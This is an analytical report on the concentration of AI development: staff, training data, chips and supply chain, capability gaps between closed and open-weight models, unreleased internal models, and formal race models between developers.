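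Epoch AI compiles headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic from company statements and press reports. When the latest count is old, Epoch AI assumes the company has kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. It warns that a newly reported number may already be months old. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, a count that is three months out of date would be 22 per cent too low. Growth can also change abruptly, as when Anthropic tripled its staff in less than a year and then, according to Contrary Research, deliberately slowed its hiring in late 2024.

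To calculate an HHI for the laboratories' researchers, an analyst would need headcounts from the same date that exclude sales, legal and other non-research staff. The figure of 5,300 for Anthropic includes all employees. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the analyst would also have to decide which of the parent company's engineers to include.

Author lists in technical reports name people who worked on a particular model, but companies can decide who counts as an author, and some, like DeepSeek, include people who are not researchers. Comparing the lists for two successive models would not give a reliable retention rate, because someone missing from the second list may have moved to another project.

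### Who moves and who stays

Reports of moves between laboratories mostly cover well-known people. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a prominent researcher from Meta Superintelligence Labs alongside ServiceNow's marketing chief and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises press coverage of a "steady exodus" of OpenAI's biggest names, several of whom are business executives. These reports show that laboratories recruit from one another, but they don't give the share of researchers who leave.

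A retention rate requires a fixed starting group. Suppose a laboratory begins the year with 1,000 people, loses 200 of them and hires 2,200 others, all of whom stay. It has kept 80 per cent of its original staff and lost 20 per cent. Dividing the 200 departures by the 3,000 people there at the end of the year gives a departure rate of less than 7 per cent, which makes the laboratory look much better at keeping people than it is.

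Rapid growth makes long-term retention especially hard to judge. Even if nobody had left Anthropic, at least 82 per cent of its staff in September 2026 would have joined since the end of 2024. Most of the staff have therefore not been there long enough to show whether they will stay for two years.

Large pay offers are evidence of how much laboratories want particular people. Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Staff at OpenAI's British arm cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, though it had only 110 staff on average, according to company accounts cited in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Even the largest offers may not keep people for long. Kabir reports that a researcher whom Meta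 recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year.

An index that weights employees by pay counts a senior researcher more than a new graduate, but it also partly measures what investors think of each company, because much of the pay is in shares. Anthropic's staff costs rose by about $2.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and EconoTimes attributes $1.9 billion of this to stock-based pay. Anthropic linked the increase to hiring, but share grants also cost more when the company's valuation is higher.

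### When models do part of the work

Headcount is a poor measure of research capacity if AI does much of the work, such as writing most of a laboratory's code. The size of the error depends on how much of the research is coding, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

Suppose that coding takes a fraction $f$ of the work and AI makes it eight times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then

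$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/8}$$

This gives a speed-up of 1.8 times when coding is half of the work and 3.3 times when it is four-fifths. If the lower figure applied to the whole staff, 5,300 people with AI would do the work of more than 9,000 without it. The speed-up could be larger if models also help design experiments and interpret results, or smaller if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips.

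AI changes how concentrated research capacity is only if it helps some laboratories more than others. If it doubles the output of every laboratory's staff, their shares of capacity don't change. But suppose two laboratories have equal numbers of researchers, and AI triples output at one while raising it by half at the other. The first then has two-thirds of their combined capacity, and the HHI between them is 5,556, while an HHI based on headcount would still be 5,000.

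Such differences are likely because laboratories have different models and different amounts of compute to run them on. A laboratory can also let its own researchers use a model months before releasing it, or never release it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

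Anthropic's spending is already shifting toward compute. It spent 2.8 times as much on compute as on staff in the first half of 2026 and nearly six times as much in the third quarter. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at $637 billion, or about $120 million per employee. Much of that compute will serve customers, but a compute count would also include the part that runs AI systems doing research, which a headcount would miss. Headcounts still help show where experienced people work, but measuring a laboratory's research capacity increasingly requires knowing how much compute its researchers have and which models they can use.

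## Why control of training data is the hardest to measure

Every developer can hold a copy of the same dataset at once, whereas a chip can be in only one data centre at a time and a researcher usually works for one laboratory. Counting chips or researchers therefore shows who has them and who doesn't, but it is unclear what a share of the world's training data would mean, and the answer depends on the kind of data.

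### Five kinds of data

| Kind of data | Who holds it | Whether rivals can copy it | What could count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who collects web pages or downloads an existing collection | Yes, unless websites block them | Fraction of useful pages a developer can reach |
| Licensed archives | Publishers and online platforms, which sell access | Legally, only if they can buy a licence too | Fraction of licence spending, or of archives under exclusive licence |
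| Users' conversations | The company that runs the chatbot | No, but they can attract users of their own | Fraction of all conversations that a company may train on |
| Paid expert work and practice tasks | The developer that paid for them, and sometimes the supplier | Not directly, but they can hire similar experts | Fraction of spending on such work |
| Text generated by models | Anyone with access to a good model | Yes, though terms of use may forbid it | Fraction of generated training text that comes from each developer's models |

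A practice task is a problem with a way to check the answer, such as a broken program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. A model tries the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

Some data belongs in several rows. Reddit's posts are public web text that its users wrote for free, and Google pays $60 million a year to license them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) describes another overlap, in which a newspaper forbids OpenAI to collect its articles for training but still lets ChatGPT open one when a user asks. If OpenAI then trains on that conversation, it may get the article anyway.

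### Why tokens are a poor unit

Counting tokens, the obvious way to measure training data, doesn't distinguish shared data from exclusive data. Suppose developers A and B each have the same 10 trillion tokens of web text, and A also has 100 billion tokens of expert work that nobody else can get. By volume, A has 50.2 per cent of the total and the HHI is 5,000, the same as for two equal developers. If we count only the data that the other developer lacks, A has 100 per cent and the HHI is 10,000. If eight more developers download the same web text, the HHI by volume falls to about 1,000, although A is still the only developer with the expert work.

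Price doesn't work well as a unit either. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) points out that a dataset's value depends on what the buyer already has. A buyer also can't judge a dataset's quality without looking at it, and a buyer who has seen all of it could have copied it.

The volume of training data is also a poor measure of its quality. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its researchers removed duplicates, selected the better text and changed the mix of data at different stages of training. Stanford HAI reports that the resulting models were competitive despite using substantially fewer tokens than other leading models. One of them, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, has about a ninetieth as many parameters as xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI calls their results on several benchmarks comparable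 and credits this to "pruning, deduplication, and curation alone".

That goes too far. Stanford HAI gives AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, as an example, but its own chart shows OLMo 3 scoring 78.1 per cent and Grok 4 scoring 92.7, so OLMo got three times as many answers wrong. The two models also differ in much more than their data. Isolating the effect of curation would require training the same model on curated and uncurated text and comparing the results. The example still makes it plausible that a small, clean dataset can be more useful than a large, dirty one, and a token count would rank those two in the wrong order.

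For several of the largest models, even a token count is unavailable, because their developers keep it secret.

### Which developers can still collect the web

Developers collect web pages with programs called crawlers. Most site owners who want to keep crawlers out state this in a file called robots.txt, which can name particular crawlers. Compliance is voluntary, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies that found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied with the file.

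*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the sites behind three public collections of web text. The audit covered about 4,000 of the largest sources and 10,000 others chosen at random, using an internet archive to recover old versions of each site's robots.txt. Among the largest sources, sites that fully blocked at least one major AI crawler or web archive supplied less than 3 per cent of the text in April 2023 and between 20 and 33 per cent a year later. Across the full collections, such sites supplied 5 to 7 per cent of the text in April 2024.

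Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at the million most visited sites in August and September 2025. A quarter of the top thousand blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with about a tenth of the full million. Among news outlets, 34 per cent blocked it, as did 55 per cent of those that a media-rating site scores highly for factual reporting.

| Crawler | Text blocked, largest sources of one collection, April 2024 | Sites blocking it, top million, 2025 |
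|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl, a public archive | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

OpenAI's much smaller disadvantage in the second column is not good evidence that the disadvantage shrank, because the columns weight sites differently. The first weights each site by how much text it supplies, while the second counts a large newspaper and a small shop equally.

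Blocking mostly restricts access to new text. Common Crawl has been saving pages since 2008, and anyone can still download them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in FineWeb-Edu, a public selection of educational text from Common Crawl, over 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl from those pages. A new developer can use the old copies but may have to pay for more recent text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti saw no decline in the educational quality of the newer text.

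Google has a different advantage, because few sites are willing to block its search crawler and disappear from its search results. Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reports that over two months Google's search crawler reached roughly 8 per cent of a sample of web pages, almost twice as many as OpenAI's or Anthropic's training crawlers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, wants Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so it has an interest in the result.

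The size of Google's lead also varies between samples. PPC Land puts the ratio of Google to OpenAI in this sample at 1.76. In the October and November 2025 figures in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*, Google's crawler reached 11.6 per cent of pages and OpenAI's reached 3.6 per cent, a ratio of 3.2. Neither set of percentages can be used to calculate an HHI, because the crawlers may have read many of the same pages. Google's percentages also cover only what it collected for search, and it may not train on all of that.

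### Public datasets and open models

The oldest concentration figures for data come from benchmark datasets, public collections that researchers use to train and compare models. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) used records from the website Papers With Code to count how often papers used each dataset. Within a typical research task, such as face recognition, the Gini was 0.60 in 2020, and the paper estimated that concentration had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Datasets created by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses.

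The Gini coefficient across institutions was above 0.80, but the HHI could be as low as about 210 if the twelve institutions had equal shares. Both figures measure influence over research, not control of data, since other researchers can usually download the same datasets.

A more recent study, *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), covers only models for satellite images and other geographic data. The three most popular benchmarks account for only 10.6 per cent of the evaluations, and the HHI cannot be above about 350, even though the reported Gini of 0.51 for benchmark use sounds fairly concentrated. Benchmarks average 2.6 uses each, so the highest possible Gini is only about 0.62. The study criticises researchers for comparing their models on too many different benchmarks.

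The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces where public training datasets come from and what their licences allow. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), covered 1,858 text datasets and found a widening gap between data that companies may use freely and restricted data, which included most of the more creative and varied sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations. North American and European organisations created 93 per cent of the text.

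The second audit also reports Gini coefficients above 0.7 for languages and countries, with no significant improvement since 2013. But the number of languages grew over that period, and adding languages with little data raises the coefficient. If the calculation included new languages only as they appeared in the data, the coefficient could have stayed flat despite some progress.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studies open models instead of datasets. It analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It counts each user at most once a day per model, and most results exclude models more than a year old because automated systems keep downloading them.

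In 2021 the HHI was about 3,000 by developer and 6,000 by country. The paper gives these figures the other way round, but an American share above 60 per cent would alone add more than 3,600 points to the HHI by country. For models released in the year to August 2025, the published shares imply an HHI by developer of only 460 to 570. The two developer figures are not quite comparable, because the largest "developer" in the recent list, with 16 per cent of downloads, mainly repackages other people's models.

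Access to models has spread much further than access to the data behind them. Models with public training data made up 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 and about 39 per cent in 2025. Anyone can run the other models, but outsiders cannot check what data the developers used or whether any of it was exclusive to them.

### Counting licensing deals

Licensing deals are the closest thing to a market for training data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in 6 and Perplexity in 3, and the buyer is unnamed in 8. If no other buyer had more than three deals, the HHI is between about 1,240 and 2,180. The lower figure assumes that the eight unnamed buyers were all different, and the higher one that OpenAI was the buyer in all eight. Depending on who the unnamed buyers were, the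 market could fall on either side of the 1,800 mark.

The index also gives every deal the same weight. Only 16 of the 73 deals have a public price, and these add up to $677.3 million. News Corp's five-year contract with OpenAI, worth roughly $250 million, equals more than a third of that total.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas compiled 78 deals. They call the market persistently fragmented in their abstract but "relatively concentrated" in a chart caption. Both descriptions could be fair, because many publishers sell to a few large buyers.

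The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) describes the newest and largest count of deals, a spreadsheet kept by Rob Kelly, who used to run a content-licensing business. In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training. Kelly now sees training as the emphasis in only 40 to 50 per cent, and many others let a chatbot look up articles when it answers a question. Using deal counts to measure access to training data therefore requires reading the terms, which are often secret.

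OpenAI's share may also be out of date. In November 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that Condé Nast was the latest major publisher to sign a multi-year deal with Meta.

Such lists leave out private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge of their own supply-chain data, and they also miss resellers. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, puts the resale of scraped content at an estimated $1 billion, more than all the publicly priced deals combined. A developer that appears in none of the lists may still have bought a lot of text.

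Most licences are non-exclusive, so a rival with enough money can usually buy the same archive. But there are exceptions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that three News Corp newspapers, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Times*, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked other popular AI crawlers.

### Whether data is the least concentrated input or the most

Some of this evidence suggests that data is the least concentrated of the three inputs. Filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied over 80 per cent of the training text for GPT-3 and Meta's first Llama, and a newcomer can download much the same text today. Developers can also generate data. In the second Data Provenance audit, model-written text grew from less than 0.1 per cent of the volume of encyclopaedia text in 2020 to 10 per cent in 2024.

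Stanford HAI reports, however, that mixing generated text with real text can make the first, general stage of training five to ten times faster but doesn't produce a better model than real text alone. There is stronger evidence that generated text helps in the later stages, in which developers refine a model for particular skills.

The opposite view is that the web gives nobody an advantage because everyone has it, so an advantage has to come from data that others can't get. On this view, users' conversations and expert work are now the scarcest inputs. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the annual revenue of Mercor, which hires specialists to write training data, at $450 million. This shows that developers pay for expert work, but it is weak evidence that the work is scarce, because several laboratories can hire from the same pool of doctors and lawyers.

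Conversations are a better example of concentrated data, because a developer with few users can't simply buy millions of real requests and corrections. Still, having the most conversations may not help much if new ones closely resemble those already collected. Data is probably the least concentrated input for the general stage of training, but it could be the most concentrated for the later stages. Determining whether it is would require evidence about how much exclusive data improves a model and how long the advantage lasts.

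The most direct test would be to train the same model twice with the same compute, once with the exclusive data and once without. A large difference in performance would show that the data matters. Researchers would then need to estimate how much a rival would have to spend on substitutes to get the same improvement. If $50 million of newly commissioned work were enough, the original data would be valuable but not scarce by the standards of companies that spend billions on compute.

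A rival might not need the data at all. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which can pass on some of what the stronger model learned from exclusive data. If the rival's model scores $S_0$ on a test before distillation and $S_1$ after it, and the stronger model scores $S_T$, the fraction of the gap that distillation closes is

$$\frac{S_1 - S_0}{S_T - S_0}$$

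If the rival's score rises from 60 to 84 and the leader scores 90, the rival has closed 80 per cent of the gap. The test should cover skills that the exclusive data was meant to teach, such as diagnosing rare diseases, because a rival can copy a model's style without learning its harder skills. Closing most of the gap within weeks would mean that exclusive data gives only a short lead.

Training on the outputs of other developers' models was already common by 2024. Longpre and colleagues audited the origins of datasets and found that four of the five models most often used to generate text datasets were OpenAI's. Those four account for up to 43 per cent of these datasets, although OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to build competing models. The audit covers only public datasets, so it would miss a company that trained on such outputs privately, and it did not measure how much skill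 passed from one model to another.

Distillation also depends on access. A developer can ban customers who seem to be copying its model, or keep its strongest model for its own staff so that rivals have none of its answers to train on.

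## Whether concentrated inputs mean concentrated capability

Shares of chips, researchers and data show who could build capable models, but the biggest holders of these inputs don't necessarily have the best models. A company that controls an input might use it to get ahead of its rivals or sell it to any developer that can pay.

### The supply chain on one scale

Akimitsu calculates an HHI for each step in making and using AI models. The figures below count companies and date from July 2026. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and advanced packaging joins the two.

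| Step | Largest share | HHI | Effective number | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 | snapshot of one platform |
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 | revenue from cloud services |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | analysts' estimates for all three makers |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | square of TSMC's share |
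| Leading-edge lithography | 100% | 10,000 | 1 | only one maker |

The lithography index is 10,000 by definition, because ASML has no competitor. The packaging index leaves out everyone except TSMC, but this makes little difference, since a single rival with the other 10 per cent would raise it only to 8,200. A bigger concern is that it covers CoWoS, TSMC's own process, and including rival processes would probably lower it. The memory index is more reliable because three companies have the whole market. With the leader at 57 per cent, the index can't be much below 4,170 however the other two divide the rest.

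The cloud index is close to the range of 1,150 to 1,450 for AI chip ownership, but this is partly a coincidence. Cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and web hosting and excludes Meta, which owns many AI chips but has no cloud business.

The index for model use is the weakest of the five. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy from a single developer. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter and American developers had 33 per cent. Those shares would give an HHI by country of about 5,450 with China in the lead, although the United States hosts around 72 per cent of the world's AI compute. Customers may prefer cheap models, so these shares are poor evidence about which models are best.

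Counting by country instead of by company can change measured concentration more than any of these flaws. Akimitsu's counts of frontier models give an index of about 490 by developer and about 4,040 by country in 2025. The index by country is about 5,539 for the first part of 2026.

The jump in 2026 is based on only 23 models. If these were a random draw from the 2025 mix of countries, the index would be that high only about 3 per cent of the time, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation. Delays in adding less prominent models to Epoch AI's database may explain the whole jump.

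The choice of unit also affects Akimitsu's main finding, that concentration rises towards the start of the supply chain. The very high scores for minerals, such as 9,804 for gallium, measure concentration among countries. But the scores in the table all measure concentration among companies, and they still rise steeply.

The supply-chain network that Cen and colleagues built seems to contradict this, since its HHI for compute and hardware is 540, the same as for 18 companies with equal shares. But the index counts each documented business tie once for every month in which it appears, whether it is a chip order worth billions or a small trial. The 15 best-connected organisations include Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, but not TSMC or ASML. A monopolist with a few huge customers has few ties to count. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show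 more concentration.

They also conclude that concentration is rising, because the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and the reciprocal of the HHI have all trended upwards. But the reciprocal of the HHI is the effective number of organisations, so a rise in it means concentration is falling. The other two measures can rise just because many small organisations have joined the network, as happened here.

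### A scale for capability

Unlike these indices, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures what models can do. It combines scores from many benchmarks because individual benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and because different models are tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles one used in education to compare students who sat different exams.

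Epoch AI assumes that a model with capability $C$ will get this score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope $\alpha$ determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

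Two models with 169 and 174 points should score about 45 and 70 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.21, or about 48 and 58 per cent if the slope is 0.08. But if the difficulty is only 145 and the slope is 0.21, both score above 99 per cent and the benchmark can't separate them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark belongs to a particular era, so using one fixed set to compare models over several years is a mistake.

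Epoch AI does not use compute or release dates to calculate the ECI. Analysts can therefore compare a developer's score with its compute, unless the compute estimate comes from benchmark scores.

An HHI of capability would be meaningless because the capability scale has no natural zero. Treating scores of 174 and 169 as holdings gives an index of 5,001. Subtracting 160 from both scores raises the index to about 5,240, even though the gap between them is unchanged. Capability gaps are easier to interpret when expressed as time.

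### What a five-point lead is worth

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter two days later gave it a record 174 points, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lead was worth

$$\frac{174 - 169}{14} \times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

By 17 November, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The four-month figure came from comparing Anthropic's latest model with OpenAI's previous one.

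Release schedules can create such leads even between equal developers. Suppose two developers both improve by 14 points a year and release a model every six months, three months apart. Whichever released last is always 3.5 points ahead, which looks like a three-month lead. The average gap over a year or more would be much better evidence of whether one is really ahead.

A five-point gap is also not very large compared with the revisions to the scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, three fewer than the November newsletter did, and that difference corresponds to about two and a half months.

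The ranking also depends on the skill. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used a different benchmark, which covers 11 fields such as chip design and law, and also found that the overall leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, did badly at software engineering.

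Safeguards can also make scores misleading. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate that model, and that testers couldn't easily tell whether they were getting it or a weaker one under the same name. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

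Even with these errors, the ranking of the leading models doesn't match the ranking of their developers by compute. OpenAI was using nearly one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, though Anthropic has been catching up. Google owns the most AI chips but did not have the top model on either the ECI or GDPx in November 2026.

### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

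The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is also a rough measure of China's lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI did in October 2025.

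Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the ECI. The other estimate, reported by The Decoder, comes from tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Finally, *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret.

| Source | What it covers | Lag |
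|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability | 3 months, or 7 points |
| Edwards and Emberson, January to May 2026 | general capability | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general capability, best Chinese open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | general capability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| AISI, 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
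| Barry, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to think that the shorter lag estimates are too low. Developers can train on public questions, or on material that closely resembles them, and a model trained this way would do worse on questions it had never seen.

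It's hard to tell whether the gap is closing. The lag that AISI measured in cybersecurity has shrunk from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder, but the lag on the ECI has grown slightly. These figures also depend on when in the release cycle the lag is measured. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December simply because 29 days had passed. In Raschka's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95.

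At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap that Edwards and Emberson found would take almost seven months to close, but they measured a lag of four months. Dividing a gap by the average rate therefore gives only a rough estimate of the lag. The estimate was especially poor for Anthropic's lead in November. No public model had passed 169 points until Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and OpenAI roughly matched it within eight days, so by Raschka's method OpenAI was at most eight days behind.

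### How developers with less compute keep up

Training methods improve, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can reach an existing level of capability, from a performance effect, in which developers who could already reach that level can use the better methods to go further. Developers with the most compute are therefore likely to discover new capabilities first, and others get them later.

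Suppose a rival has $1/k$ of the leader's training compute. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, and the rival's own compute grows by a factor of $c$. The rival will match the leader's current model after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln (g \times c)} \text{ years}$$

If both factors equal three, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about a year. On the same assumptions, a four-month lag would mean the rival had about half of the leader's compute. If the best Chinese developers have much less than half, efficiency alone can't explain how they stay so close.

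Distillation probably explains some of how rivals keep up, and they can also read published research or hire people who know the methods. Renting chips helps too. Anthropic shares the top of the ECI although it rents nearly all its compute, and Chinese companies rent about a million H100 equivalents abroad.

Monopolies earlier in the supply chain do little to favour one developer over another as long as the monopolist sells to all of them. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so its 90 per cent share of advanced packaging puts none of the three ahead. That could change if a company used its control of a bottleneck to deny an input to its rivals further along the chain. Economists call this foreclosure, and Akimitsu cites Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole's description of it. Governments can also deny inputs through export controls, and then the concentration of an input does affect which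 countries have capable models.

A model that is months behind can still be powerful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that led the open-weight group in Barry's comparison. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why the leaders could still pull away

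Separate indices for chips, researchers and data can understate how few developers have everything needed to train a frontier model. Suppose there are 20 companies, and each of the three inputs is split equally among five of them. The HHI for each input is 2,000. If a frontier model requires all three inputs and only two companies have them all, only those two can train one, and the HHI for frontier developers would be at least 5,000.

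Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) that economies of scale and scope push the market for these models towards concentration. Economies of scale arise because a developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. If training costs $F$ and serving each of $n$ users costs $v$, the average cost per user is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

If a company spends $10 billion on training and $50 to serve each user, its average cost per user is $150 with 100 million users and $60 with a billion. With more users, it can charge less or spend more on its next model. Economies of scope arise because one general model can write software and summarise contracts, which makes it cheap to enter another market.

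Rising costs also limit how many developers can survive. If developers earn $200 billion a year in total and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier, at most ten can cover their costs. If each must spend $60 billion, at most three can. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

The argument that scale leads to concentration is strong for the long run, but no single leader has emerged yet. Rivals overtake the best models within months, so the leader has to keep paying for new ones, and a rival with enough money can catch up at the next release. Investors can also support a developer for years before its revenue covers its costs, so the number of developers at the frontier may depend heavily on how long investors will keep funding losses.

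AI that speeds up research could make a lead grow. Suppose the leader is 5 points ahead and its own models raise its progress from 14 to 21 points a year, while its rival's progress stays at 14. After a year, the gap is 12 points, or more than ten months of progress at the old rate. This assumes the rival has no comparable models to use. If the leader sells access to its best model, rivals can use it to speed up their own research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using its scale to look for this kind of acceleration. Fable 5.2's score was above the earlier trend, but one model is too little evidence of a lasting change.

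US policy may soon show how much the followers depend on copying and imported chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The best Chinese open-weight model is now about three months behind. If the lag grew to nine months, it would mean that concentrated inputs matter more than they have seemed to so far.

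### Stronger models inside the laboratories

All these comparisons use models that people outside the labs can test. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios did not report scores that could be compared with the ECI, so the size of the gap is unknown.

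The true lead depends on how long each developer waits before releasing a model:

$$\text{true lead} = \text{public lead} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

If the public lead is three months, and the leader waits six months to release a model while the follower waits one, the true lead is eight months. These delays are invented, but they show that the true lead could be much longer than the public one. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, which would make the correction smaller. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI is just as uncertain, because their internal models could differ greatly in capability.

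The problem may soon get worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. If other leading developers did the same for six months, the best public score would not change. Open-weight models improving at 14 points a year would gain 7 points and close most of an 8-point gap. Capability would appear to be spreading in the public data, even if the leaders' internal models were improving faster than ever.

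Publishing scores for internal models would help only if the scores were on the public scale. Anthropic has its own version of the index, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, most of these benchmarks are internal, and they overlap too little with the public data for the two sets of scores to be compared directly. Outsiders would need Anthropic to run its unreleased models on the public benchmarks, or to let someone else run them.

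## What race models predict about the number and closeness of developers

A developer with a rival close behind may feel it has no time for caution. Researchers have built formal models to work out when this pressure is strongest and whether it grows with the number of developers. The models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't forecast the real chance of a disaster. Some of the conclusions reverse when a single assumption changes.

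### A race in which safety costs speed

Several later papers extend or answer a short model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. A number of teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability $c$ at random, with every value from 0 to $\mu$ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

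$$c - s$$

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference, because nobody builds their AI.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e = 0$, teams don't mind who wins, and when $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

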